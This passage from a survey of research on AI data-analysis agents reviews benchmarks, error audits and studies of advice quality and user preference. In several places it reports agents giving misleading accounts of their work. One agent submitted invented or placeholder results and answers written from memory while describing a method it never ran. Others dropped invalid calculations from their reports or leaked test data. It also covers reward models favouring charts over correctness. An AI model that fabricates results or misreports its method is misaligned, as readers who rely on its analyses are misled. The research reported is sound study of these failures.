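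The mistakes often happen before any advanced statistics. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) traced the wrong values that data agents reported and found that most came from using the wrong slice of the data or misreading documents and web pages, not from arithmetic. Language models did the tracing, so the exact shares are uncertain. A reader could catch some of these errors if the report named the slice, for example "orders dispatched in March, excluding exchanges", instead of saying only "I calculated the average return rate".

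An agent can also do an invalid calculation and then leave it out of its report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), named after a five-stage procedure for improving industrial processes, reports an expert audit of 60 pieces of work by 11 agents. In 40 of these, the data ruled out a standard step, so the agent was supposed to skip it. The audit included 32 in which the agent took the step anyway. In 17 of those, the report drew a conclusion that the data ruled out or recommended an action based on such a conclusion. In the other 15, the report omitted the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

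| | Valid calculation | Report acceptable to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard step ruled out | 17% | 50% |
| Standard step appropriate | 90% | 75% |

The percentages in the top row are adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample. Someone who checked only the code would underrate the agents in the top row and overrate those in the bottom row, where some agents did the right calculation but wrote a report that the experts rejected. The bottom row has 20 cases, so that gap is only a few reports. LLM judges agreed with the experts only moderately, so replacing the experts with a model would have made the audit less reliable.

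In the worst case, the agent never used the method it described. *OmicsBench* (2026) tested agents on long analyses of biological data. Most agents failed by submitting far too many or too few results. Grok 4.3 was the exception, with invented or placeholder output making up 20% of its classified failures, compared with at most 7% for any other agent. In a separate grouping by cause, half of Grok's failed attempts came from writing the answer from memory. A reader who couldn't see the code couldn't detect this from any written justification.

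### Data leakage

Some faulty methods make results look better than they are. *Data leakage*, for example, happens when a model's training or testing uses information that wouldn't be available when someone relies on its predictions.

Suppose the shop wants to predict, as each parcel leaves the warehouse, whether the customer will return it. Last year's records include the date of any refund. A program that uses this date will be almost 100% accurate on last year's orders, because only returned parcels have one. But no parcel has a refund date when it leaves the warehouse, so the program will predict that nobody will return anything. With a return rate of 8%, it will miss every return but still be right 92% of the time.

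Leakage is often hard to spot. The number of emails from a customer can reveal whether they returned a parcel, because they may have written to ask how to return it. Leakage can also occur between the records used to build a model and those used to test it. If the same orders appear in both, the model can score well by memorizing them.

This undermines one of the most natural justifications, "I chose this model because it was the most accurate." Suppose an agent tries ten models. Nine use only legitimate columns and reach 93% accuracy, while the tenth uses the refund date and reaches 99%. If the agent picks the highest score, it will pick the only model that doesn't work. Its stated reason is true and matches what it did, but the method is unsound. A better defense would state when the shop recorded each column.

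*LeakBench* (2026) tested for this in medical predictions by comparing language-model agents with conventional software that selects variables automatically. The tests used simulated hospitals and the records of real ones, including a set of 430,000 admissions. The goal of maximizing the score consistently pushed systems towards information that doctors wouldn't have had at the time of the prediction. The language models often used this information, but the pressure affected the conventional software too, so it comes from rewarding the score rather than from anything peculiar to language models. The researchers propose having a separate program check the method before anyone accepts the result. They describe their test as an audit, not a benchmark calibrated against experts, so it doesn't show whether a human analyst would do better.

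Agents built for scientific research have made related mistakes. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports experiments in which two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, used test data during training and favored easier benchmarks over representative ones.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the agent's own check misled it. The agent, running on MiniMax-M3, was trying to reproduce a published study that sorted signals into classes. It generated artificial signals by giving each class its own range of curves and adding noise. It then fitted the same type of curve to each noisy signal before classifying it, and accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the 28.8-point gain in the published study. The agent took the match as validation, and a reader would probably have been reassured by it too. But the fitting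 step had recovered the numbers the agent had used to create the classes, so almost any classifier could easily have told the classes apart.

### How many methods a group of analysts tries

When several methods are defensible, it matters whether the answer depends on which one the analyst picked. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, studied this using #fincap, a project in which 164 teams of finance researchers had tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. One hypothesis was that clients' share of trading volume had not changed over time. Testing even this involves many choices, including whether to measure the share daily or yearly, whether to drop unusual days and how to define a change.

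The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the teams' instructions and a description of the data, but not the trades themselves, which were confidential. They ran the model's code on their own computers. If the code failed, they sent the model the error message, and it revised the code. They repeated this process to get a range of estimates to compare with the human range.

The model's estimates were typically less spread out than the teams'. On most hypotheses, they also followed a different distribution, and the medians were further apart when a hypothesis required more judgment. To find out why, Huang and colleagues broke each analysis into individual decisions. The model kept making the same choices where the teams varied. It almost never measured anything daily, which many teams did. It also rarely removed the opening and closing periods of trading or treated extreme values, although a fair number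 of teams did.

The largest differences came from how the model and the teams calculated a trend. GPT-5.2 usually fitted a straight line to the yearly or monthly values. Some teams did the same, while others used the average percentage change or a logarithmic version of it. Suppose clients' share of trading goes from 50% to 25% and back to 50%. A straight line fitted to the three values is flat. But the percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25%, so a team that averaged them would report growth even though the share ended where it began.

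In this example, the model's usual choice is the better one. Huang and colleagues call any systematic difference from the human results "AI error", but they accept that some of these differences may correct human errors. Comparing the model only with the best human work barely changed the gap, so weak human teams don't explain it. However, the human results reflect accepted practice, and the study doesn't show whether the model or the human teams were closer to the truth.

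The lower spread seems to contradict Perrett and colleagues, who found Codex very inconsistent. The difference is partly due to how each study measured spread. Huang and colleagues looked at medians and the middle range of the estimates, which a few absurd values hardly affect, whereas a single absurd value can determine a standard deviation. Huang and colleagues' agent could also fix code that failed. Both studies found little variety in the choice of method, with Codex trying only two approaches in 20 attempts.

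A narrow range of methods can give a user false confidence. If a manager asks a model the same question five times and gets similar answers, the model may just have made the same choices each time. Five human analysts would be more likely to disagree, and their disagreement would show how much the answer depends on the method. For the couriers' delivery times, a model that always used the median would always name North. The manager could learn more by asking the model to repeat the analysis with the average and with the share of late parcels.

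It isn't clear how far this result applies to other models. Huang and colleagues found similar choices in o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but OpenAI made all of these. GPT-5.2 also identified the choices in its own code, in a separate step, so any misreadings would affect the comparison.

### Judging someone else's method

A model could also help by criticizing someone else's analysis. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one found in mice contributes to breast cancer. The models and a panel of specialists filled in the same long questionnaire about each paper, covering its reliability, the strength of its evidence and whether it met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Three specialists read each paper without seeing the models' answers.

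The researchers treated each model as a fourth specialist and checked whether adding it lowered the agreement within the group. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano didn't lower it significantly, so their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. Two Gemini models also did well on most questions, but they often accepted that a paper had met a criterion for causation when the experts did not. All four models dated from 2025.

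This is good evidence that GPT-5 could read a scientific paper much as a specialist does, but it is easier to fit in with a group whose members disagree. At least two of the three specialists agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but two of three people must agree when a question has only two options. Their agreement was just 0.34 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers considered this measure misleading for such small groups and designed their own.

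The models were weakest at appraising methods and noticing contradictions within a paper, the skills a reader needs to challenge an analysis. The study can't show whether people are better at either. The specialists answered the questions that needed knowledge of cancer or viruses, while a single trainee with a background in biostatistics answered those about statistics and contradictions. The researchers therefore had no range of human opinion to compare the models with and couldn't calculate how often an expert would have made the same mistakes.

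## Turning findings into a recommendation

An analyst can find a real difference, measure it properly and still leave the reader unsure what to do about it. A recommendation also depends on the reader's goal, the available options and what each costs. Good advice includes how strong the case has to be before the reader acts and what conditions would reverse the recommendation.

### One finding, two recommendations

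Suppose South's new courier charges 80 cents less per parcel than the old one, and the shop has correctly found that the switch causes 180 extra returns a month. On 6,000 monthly orders, the new contract saves $4,800, while the extra returns cost $3,600 at $20 each. What to recommend from this finding depends on the owner's goal. An owner who wants to cut costs should keep the new courier, which leaves the shop $1,200 a month better off. An owner who mainly wants customers to come back may prefer to pay more for the old one and avoid disappointing customers on another 180 orders a month.

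The analyst can express their disagreement as a break-even cost per return. Dividing $4,800 by 180 gives $26.67, so the old courier is the better choice if each extra return costs the shop more than that. The $20 figure covers only postage and handling. If each return also loses the shop $10 of profit on future orders, the total is $30, and the old courier becomes the better choice.

The shop would rarely be certain that the courier was to blame. Suppose lost orders bring the cost of a return to $40, so that the extra returns cost $7,200 a month. If *p* is the probability that going back to the old courier would prevent them, switching pays when

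> *p* × $7,200 > $4,800

or when *p* is above 67%. An analyst who thinks the chance is 50% should advise keeping the new courier, at least until someone has looked at why the parcels came back.

For the owner who wants to cut costs and is sure of the cause, a complete recommendation might be: "Keep the new courier, because it saves $1,200 a month after the extra returns. Switch back if its price advantage falls below 60 cents a parcel, or if a return turns out to cost more than $26.67." The shop may also have a third option, such as asking the new courier to handle parcels more carefully. If the analyst never considers it, recommending even the better of the other two could be poor advice.

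The table of returns doesn't include the owner's goal. A model that has only the table can ask for the goal or give a recommendation for each likely one. If it picks a goal without saying so, the reader may follow advice suited to a different goal.

### DAComp's business questions

In *DAComp* (2025), Lei, Meng and colleagues tested whether data agents can produce this kind of advice from a database. The benchmark has 100 open-ended analysis questions and 110 tasks about building and maintaining databases. One question asks the agent, as a Coca-Cola sales leader, which types of sales outlet should get more contracts and which fewer, given data on sales targets, complaints and volume. The databases for the analysis questions have about four tables and 85 columns on average. The agent explores each database with code and writes a report.

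Such questions have several good answers, so the rubric has separate criteria for each valid method. Experts listed these methods, which Lei and colleagues call paths, for each part of a question. An LLM judge picks the path closest to what the agent did and applies only that path's criteria. In one question, for example, the agent must compare four sales regions across three customer groups and recommend where to expand. It can measure market share by sales or by orders, and profitability by ordinary or risk-adjusted profit margin. A typical question has about 13 paths and 22 criteria.

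If an agent uses an unlisted method, the judge considers whether it suits the question, whether the agent carried it out properly and whether the conclusions follow. Lei and colleagues also checked their lists against answers from five models and found that the listed paths covered every approach the models took. This is weaker evidence that the lists are complete if models tend to repeat the same few methods, as GPT-5.2 did with the stock-index trades, because an experienced analyst might take a path that none of the five models tried.

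The criteria fall into three groups. Accuracy, meaning correct figures and methods, carries 66% of the weight. Insightfulness, which covers interpretation and advice, carries 20%, and completeness, or doing every part of the task, carries 14%.

In the question about regions, the recommendation earns at most 2 of the 15 points. To get them, the agent has to present a plan with priorities, steps with measurable targets, a rationale, some control of risks and a timeline, but it doesn't have to state the company's goal. The agent also ranks the combinations of region and customer group by a weighted score of its own design, and the judge checks that the ranking follows from the weights. An agent that gave most weight to profit could therefore recommend one region, an agent that gave most weight to sales could recommend another, and both could get full marks. This is fair to the agents because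 the question leaves the goal open, but where a company expanded would depend on which agent's advice it followed.

The rubric provides 60% of the final score. The other 40% comes from comparing the report with five baseline reports on readability, analytical depth and visualization:

> Comparison score = max(0, number of baselines it beats − number it loses to) ÷ number of comparisons

A report scores (3 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.4, if it beats three baselines, ties with one and loses to one. It scores 0 whether it loses to all five or ties with all five. Lei and colleagues made the baselines by combining the output of several language models, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that an agent had beaten a human analyst. Advice also carries little weight in the comparison. The judge can add or subtract up to 10 points for analytical depth, and only 1 of these is for estimating what a recommendation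 would achieve.

Human experts graded 300 reports on more than 7,000 criteria to check the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.83, compared with 0.91 among the experts themselves. The experts agreed only moderately on readability, at 0.60. Using four other judges hardly changed the ranking of the models, but GPT-5's score ranged from 54 to 72. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single score. Agreement on the criteria also doesn't show that a company would do well to follow the highest-scoring advice.

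### Does insight still lag behind completeness?

All the models in the original test date from 2025 or earlier. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested four newer ones in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*. The table shows some of the original results and all four newer ones, each out of 100.

| Model | Completeness | Accuracy | Insightfulness | Readability | Depth | Visualization | Overall |
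|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tested in 2025* | | | | | | | |
| o3 | 41 | 30 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 30 | 41 | 52 | 36 | 13 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 44 | 57 | 44 | 77 | 27 | 51 |
| *Tested in 2026* | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 47 | 65 | 84 | 81 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70 | 53 | 69 | 91 | 89 | 63 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 58 | 72 | 95 | 93 | 62 | 73 |
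| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84 | 68 | 82 | 98 | 94 | 76 | 82 |

In 2025, all nine models that Lei and colleagues ran with their own agent scored 4 to 17 points lower on insightfulness than on completeness. By October 2026 the gap had almost disappeared. Three of the newer models scored lower on insightfulness by about 2 points or less, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on it than on completeness.

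o3 behaved much like an analyst who fluently lists figures. It was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored 17 points lower on insightfulness, 24 to 41. Lei and colleagues call this "calculator behavior". In one of their examples, an agent analyzed data on students with suicidal thoughts. It selected the right students and calculated every statistic correctly, but when it had to combine the results into a profile of high-risk students, it just listed the numbers again. It also left out the required statement of limitations and safety warning.

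The newer models' lead probably has several causes besides better judgment. Wang and colleagues instructed their agents to concentrate on analysis and "actionable recommendations", which may have raised the insight scores. Their agents also competed against baseline reports assembled from older models, and those reports had become easy to beat. Readability and depth scores are now mostly above 80, so they no longer distinguish the best models.

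An overall score can also be a poor measure of how good the advice is. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54 overall, only slightly above GPT-5's 51, mainly because Luna rarely draws charts. In a separate test where models could use charts or text, Luna used only text for 198 of 200 tasks. Luna's insight score of 65 is much closer to Claude Sonnet 5's. ChartMind, a method by Wang and colleagues that gives agents written lessons about analysis and charts, raised the four overall scores by 1.7 to 5.5 points.

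Accuracy is now the weakest of the three rubric scores for all four newer models, 14 to 20 points below completeness. This matters because every recommendation rests on figures. The insight points are supposed to reward conclusions drawn from correct results, yet the models earned a larger share of them than of the accuracy points. The models may have drawn their conclusions from the parts they got right, or the accuracy criteria may be stricter, since many require a specific value. But the judge may also have credited sensible conclusions based on wrong numbers, and a reader of the report could make the same mistake.

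Lei and colleagues' error analysis of four models from 2025 also found that, on average, most failures (59%) came from running the analysis and calculating, while 21% came from planning and 20% from interpretation. In one case, an agent comparing sales channels averaged unit prices without weighting them by revenue, and so drew misleading conclusions about which channels were profitable. Its plan was sound, and someone reading only the conclusions would have had no reason to doubt them.

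The models from 2025 did best on questions about what had happened and scored much lower on questions about why it had happened or what to do next. Wang and colleagues don't break down their results by type of question, so it isn't clear whether the newer models still do worse on questions that call for a decision.

### Advice that is actionable but wrong

An older study, *Beyond Words* (2024), shows how much accuracy and usefulness can differ. Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human experts on security risks at an Italian company. Each case briefly described a situation, such as a login system that the company's own programmers had built but never tested. The analyst had to name any threats to the system and the weaknesses that made them more likely. Three reviewers with 15 to 45 years of experience then judged the answers.

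| | Accuracy | Share of flagged risks that were real | Share of real risks found | Rated actionable | Rated comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86% | 89% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, average | 57% | 51% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 after extra training on company cases | 83% | 83% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The standard models found as many of the real risks as the experts, but about half of the risks they reported were false alarms. The reviewers still rated 87% of the models' analyses as actionable, meaning that a reader could understand the threat and act on it. A company could therefore pay for protection against a threat it didn't face.

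Whether that is bad advice depends on the costs. Esposito and colleagues argue that in security work a missed threat is usually worse than a false alarm. If a break-in would cost $1 million and a countermeasure costs $10,000 and always works, it pays to act on any threat with more than a 1% chance. If the countermeasure costs $600,000, a 50% chance isn't enough to justify buying it.

The experts' 0% for actionability probably reflects the form of their answers. The GPT-3.5 model with extra training also got 0%, although it was far more accurate than the standard models. Its training examples were finished analyses from the company, and the one Esposito and colleagues print mostly assigns official codes to threats and weaknesses. If the experts answered the same way, they told the reader what was wrong without explaining how to fix it. The reviewers also marked every actionable analysis as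 comprehensive, so they may not have distinguished between the two qualities.

The difference in comprehensiveness between models and experts wasn't statistically significant. The experts weren't very senior, with five and three years' experience, and they took about three hours on average, compared with 14 minutes for the models. Both models are long out of date, so the 57% is no guide to current accuracy. But the result is still a reason to be careful with ratings of advice, because reviewers can find an answer clear and practical when the problem it addresses doesn't exist.

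### Grades for whole reports

The CFA Institute comparison of SWOT analyses favored the models. It covered Deutsche Telekom, Daiichi Sankyo and Kirby Corporation, the stocks that analysts rated most highly in their respective regions in February 2025. According to Michael Schopf, the portfolio manager who wrote up the comparison, the models often identified risks and strategic gaps that the analysts had missed. With detailed prompts, some models also gave deeper and more specific analyses than the analysts did. Better prompts improved the models' results by up to 40%.

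Choosing the analysts' favorites was a good test of whether a model would question a popular view, but it also meant the analysts had probably said little about weaknesses. Almost any company has more risks than a short report can mention. The published summary doesn't include scores for the analysts or report whether the extra risks later affected the companies. A SWOT analysis also doesn't settle whether to invest, since a company with ten weaknesses can still be a good investment if its shares are cheap enough.

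Models from early 2026 also did well on complete student projects. For *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), Hughes and Alexander adapted an upper-year undergraduate assignment from the University of Toronto. The student or model chooses a dataset published by the city, writes code to download, clean and test it, and writes a short paper with graphs and references. Two people marked 40 student projects against a 45-point rubric, and the researchers used these marks to develop and check an automated grader. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then applied the rubric to five projects from each of seven models.

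Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85% and GPT-5.2 averaged 82%, both above the 80% that separates a B+ from an A−. Gemini 3 Flash came close with 78%. GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old, got 32%. Five projects are too few for a reliable ranking. A Claude model was also grading another Claude model, although Hughes and Alexander got consistent results when they checked the grading with GPT-5.2. The researchers also helped the models by splitting the work into steps and offering only a handful of datasets.

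The best models could therefore do this assignment about as well as a good undergraduate. Their marks were less impressive where they had to decide what the reader needed to know. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly full marks for testing its data but only 2.8 out of 4 for the abstract, and no other model got full marks for the abstract either. Hughes and Alexander found that the models' abstracts, introductions and discussions were well written but tended not to communicate much. Many models also struggled to explain how something in the real world becomes an entry in a dataset, which an analyst needs to know before advising anyone to act on that entry. (Models lost marks for words on a banned list as well, one of which was "insights".)

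None of the rubric's 17 categories covers recommendations. A project could get an A without telling the city of Toronto what to do, which is reasonable for an assignment about telling a story with data. But it means the 85% is evidence about carrying out and presenting an analysis, not about advising someone.

Tests on paid work have the same limitation, although the results are striking. In the updated GDPval results, the top model won or tied about 74% of blind comparisons with professionals. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

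These figures are good evidence that models can increasingly deliver finished work that a client would accept, but they provide very little evidence about the quality of the models' advice. Many of the projects don't call for advice. When one does, graders can prefer a polished report with a weak recommendation to a rougher report with a better one, because they judge the product as a whole. The buy and sell calls in *Deep FinResearch Bench* were a more direct test because they could be checked against later share prices. Most business recommendations can't be checked this way, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the company had done something else.

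### Equity reports after analysts got an AI tool

Researchers can check financial analysts' forecasts against what later happened, so they can also study how people's judgment changes when AI gives them more material. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2026), Xue, Zhang and Zhu studied FactSet, a financial data service that many analysts already used. In December 2023, FactSet launched Mercury, an AI tool that answers questions using the company's data and produces charts and presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

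Xue, Zhang and Zhu collected 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024. They compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch:

> Estimated effect = change in reports citing FactSet − change in other reports

The subtraction removes trends that affected all analysts. The researchers also adjusted for differences between analysts, brokers, companies and dates.

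After the launch, reports citing FactSet became much richer than the others. They drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. These reports would have scored higher on a rubric for thoroughness.

The accuracy of the earnings forecasts, relative to other recent forecasts for the same company, fell by 0.157 standard deviations. The reports also prompted less trading. Unusual trading around their release fell by about 21% of its average level, which suggests that investors found less in the reports to act on.

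The decline was concentrated among analysts who had little attention to spare because they followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among the rest. The richer reports also contained more conflicting evidence, such as one sign that earnings would rise and another that they would fall. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool made information easier to gather but left analysts with more of it to check and weigh.

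To test this explanation, they trained a conventional forecasting program on signals from the same reports, combined with the companies' accounts and recent forecasts by other analysts. Its accuracy didn't fall after the launch, even for the busy analysts' reports, which suggests the available information hadn't become worse. But the program received only counts of positive, neutral and negative signals from each report, and its accuracy may have come mostly from the accounts and other forecasts. It might therefore have stayed accurate even if the AI tool had supplied some false claims.

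The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet, but not whether an analyst had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the launch, so the later group may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. Reports citing the three rival data services showed no similar change, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation. The AI tools of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than current ones, and a newer tool might do more of the checking itself.

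The study measured earnings forecasts rather than buy or sell recommendations, but both require an analyst to weigh conflicting evidence and settle on one answer. Xue and colleagues suggest that AI tools should rank and reconcile the evidence they find, and that managers should give analysts fewer companies to cover at once where possible.

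## Why models list figures, and what changes it

After financial analysts got an AI tool, their reports covered more topics and their forecasts became less accurate. Models working alone often cover too much as well, and there are four plausible explanations. The model may lack information about who is asking or why. People may reward answers that cover more. Benchmarks may consist mostly of descriptive tasks. Or the model may write findings down as it produces them, without choosing among them afterwards.

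Testing whether one of these factors causes models to list figures requires changing it and checking whether the analysis changes too. Researchers have done something like this for missing goals and for writing without selecting, with mixed results. The evidence that readers' preferences and benchmarks are causes is mainly correlational. Models also write some lists simply because they were asked to, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when Cheng and colleagues told it to write five bullet points.

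### Missing goals and background

Listing every finding is reasonable when a model has no information about the reader. Suppose a table supports five findings, and each of five possible readers needs a different one. Reporting all five helps every reader, while reporting one helps only one of them, but the full list also gives each reader four useless sentences to read. If this is why models write lists, telling a model what the reader has to decide should make it report fewer findings and choose them better, especially when the question is open.

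Some evidence fits this explanation, since GPT-4o's score for findings on InsightBench fell by a third when it wasn't given a specific goal. But the score doesn't penalize padding, so it can't show whether having a goal also made the list shorter.

Background knowledge is harder to supply. In a side test, Cheng and colleagues used a program to search the web based on the question and the extracted data, then had GPT-4 write its bullet points from both the data and the search results. The search added little more than one sentence of context. This was a small test of an old model, so it doesn't show what a good briefing would achieve. A web search is also unlikely to find what a particular company is about to decide, and it wouldn't have found that the shop had switched couriers.

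Telling a model the purpose of its work can also distort the work. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls and score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. The model did this once with each of two prompts, which were identical except that one included a sentence saying the score would later help predict the company's stock return that month.

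To see how well the scores predicted returns, the researchers ranked the companies by score each month and subtracted the bottom fifth's average return from the top fifth's. They did this separately for the months before and after October 2023, the model's *knowledge cutoff* (the date its training data end).

| Prompt | Monthly gap in returns before the cutoff | Monthly gap after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
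| Purpose not stated | 1.07% | 2.24% |
| Purpose stated | 1.55% | 2.27% |

Before the cutoff, stating the purpose widened the gap by almost half a percentage point per month, but it made practically no difference afterwards. If the extra sentence had helped the model read the transcripts, it should have helped in both periods. Cao and colleagues conclude that the sentence led the model to draw on what it had learned in training about how the companies later performed.

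They found a clear example in the reasoning GPT-5 wrote before scoring First Republic Bank for April 2023. When the prompt stated the purpose, GPT-5 mentioned the bank's failure on May 1, which was still in the future, and gave a score of −0.55. Without the purpose, it kept to the transcript and scored the bank 0.3.

Merely discussing whether sentiment predicts stock returns earlier in the same chat raised the scores' predictive power about as much as the explicit sentence did. Telling the model to audit its own score for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%. Gemini 2.5, which has a later cutoff, showed the same pattern.

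This is a reason to have the model calculate the measures before anyone mentions the hoped-for result, and Cao and colleagues similarly recommend keeping measurement separate from evaluation. The model can still be told the report's purpose, because the choice of what to report should depend on the reader's decision, though a sentiment score should be the same whatever its use. The risk from hindsight is probably smaller with a company's private data, because a model can't recall outcomes that weren't in its training data. Its answers can still lean towards an expected result, as GPT-6.1 Sol's did in Liu's experiment when the prompt mentioned earlier research.

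Experiments have shown that stating a goal changes what models produce. It is still a conjecture that models list figures because they aren't given a goal, since none of these studies gave a model the same table with and without telling it what decision the reader had to make, and counted how often it restated figures.

### Readers who prefer complete analyses

If people prefer longer lists of results, training models to please them will produce models that write such lists. The best evidence about what people prefer comes from *DSArena*, a website where 779 users cast 2,038 votes over four months. Users submitted their own data and questions. Two of 12 models then analyzed the data with the same tools, and the user chose between the finished analyses without knowing which models had produced them.

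Users gave reasons for 1,751 of their votes and could choose more than one per vote. They chose "more complete" for 60.9% of these votes, "more accurate" for 48.5%, "better charts" for 31.8% and "faster" for 11.1%. The form had no option for "more useful" or "more relevant to a decision". Users who cared most about that had to write it under "other" or choose a different reason, so the percentages can't show whether completeness matters more to them than usefulness.

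A complete analysis can also be free of padding. In a task about health spending, the winner got credit for fitting a separate model for each country and checking for nonlinear relationships, which a careful analyst might also do.

The researchers also measured nine features of each analysis, including its length and number of charts, and used a regression to estimate how each was related to winning. The regression adjusts for which two models were competing, since a stronger model might both win more often and draw more charts. They ran it for each feature separately and for all nine together. Six of the nine features are shown here.

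| Feature | Votes won by the analysis with more of it | Odds ratio, feature alone | Odds ratio, all nine together | 95% interval, all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 57% | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.36 to 2.14 |
| Running time | 69% | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.29 to 1.99 |
| Tables | 69% | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.34 to 1.91 |
| Files produced | 67% | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.01 to 1.57 |
| Words | 68% | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.26 |
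| Pages | 50% | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 to 1.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.68 means that having one standard deviation more charts (on a logarithmic scale) than the other analysis multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68. If two analyses were otherwise evenly matched, the extra charts would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 63%. The same increase in tables would raise it to 61%.

The analysis with more words won 68% of the time, but word count had no clear effect once the regression accounted for the other features. Readers seem to have favored analyses for showing more results rather than for having more prose. But the interval for word count is wide, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

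These are still correlations. An analysis with more charts may have won because its model had investigated more, and the charts were a by-product. To find out, someone would have to add uninformative charts to a finished analysis and see whether it won more votes.

### When the better charts are in the less correct report

Three LLM judges also voted on 500 of the pairs and agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time. In 37 of these pairs, the judges considered one report more correct and the other's charts better. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5%), while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time.

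One of the disagreements involved data on how long an event took to happen. The user preferred the report with stronger charts. Two of the judges said they preferred the other report because it allowed for cases in which the event hadn't happened yet and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

The 40.5% is only weak evidence that attractive charts can outweigh a correct analysis. LLM judges decided which report was correct, and the study doesn't describe human experts checking their decisions. The users knew their own data and may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the judges. Even if the judges were always right, 15 out of 37 is close enough to half that the users might have had no preference. The judges' own high percentages are unsurprising, since their votes probably agree with their views on correctness.

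The 500 pairs may not be typical either. Among them, users chose the report with more pages 69% of the time, compared with 50% in the full dataset. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so either the sample was unusual or the two calculations handled pages differently.

### How votes could train a model to write lists

Developers can use votes like these to train a model. They first train a separate *reward model*, which gives each analysis a score *r*, so that the scores predict the votes:

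> Probability that a user prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Developers train a reward model to predict which analyses users will choose, then train the language model to produce analyses that the reward model scores highly. If users tend to choose analyses with more charts and tables, the reward model will learn to give those analyses higher scores. The language model can then raise its score by adding charts and tables, even where the question doesn't call for them.

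The *DSArena* results suggest how strong this incentive might be. The odds ratio of 1.68 for one standard deviation more charts corresponds to a difference in *r* of 0.52 (ln 1.68). The two highest-ranked models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were 0.77 apart on the same kind of scale. By this rough comparison, one standard deviation more charts corresponded to about two-thirds of the gap between the top two models, and extra charts are much easier to produce than better judgment.

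The ranking shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol did best in votes that cited accuracy, but Claude Opus 5 did best in votes that cited completeness or charts, and ranked first overall.

The researchers propose training reward models on their votes, perhaps combined with automatic checks of the statistics. They don't report having done so. Developers do train models on human preferences, but nothing in this study shows that such training made current models list figures. This explanation is a plausible conjecture until someone publishes a direct test, which would compare the same model before and after preference training.

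Replacing the users with LLM judges would change the incentive but not remove it. Charts influenced the judges less than they did the users, but the judges more often chose analyses with more tool calls and files. The judges also favored stated limitations, so a model trained on their votes might add caveats instead of the charts it would add if trained on users' votes. To deal with users' impatience, the researchers suggest that an agent first deliver a short report on its main findings and then continue the analysis. This might do more to encourage selection, because the agent would have to decide early what its main findings are.

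### Benchmarks that ask for description

Developers also use benchmarks to improve models, so models tend to get better at what the benchmarks test. Gomm and colleagues found that data-analysis benchmarks have only recently begun to test more than looking up and aggregating values. Most benchmarks check whether an answer is valid but leave its usefulness "largely unmeasured".

Many benchmark questions also specify choices that an analyst would normally make. *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) reprints an example from the benchmark Infi-DA-Bench, which asks which countries had unusually high or low income per person in 1982. The question specifies the column, the rule for what counts as unusual, and the format of the answer. The scoring program marks a correct answer as wrong if its format is wrong. A model can get full marks on such questions without deciding which questions are worth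 asking.

Even their example of an open-ended task, from InsightBench, includes instructions to examine the distributions of warranty periods and costs and the correlation between the two. It ends with a request for "5 data-driven insights", much like the instruction GPT-4 received in 2023.

According to Gomm and colleagues, benchmark questions routinely mention columns, files or values that a person unfamiliar with the data couldn't know. In all but two of the benchmarks they analyzed, most questions also had more than one reasonable interpretation, yet scoring largely relied on a single reference answer. An agent that noticed the ambiguity and chose the interpretation that mattered to the reader could therefore lose points.

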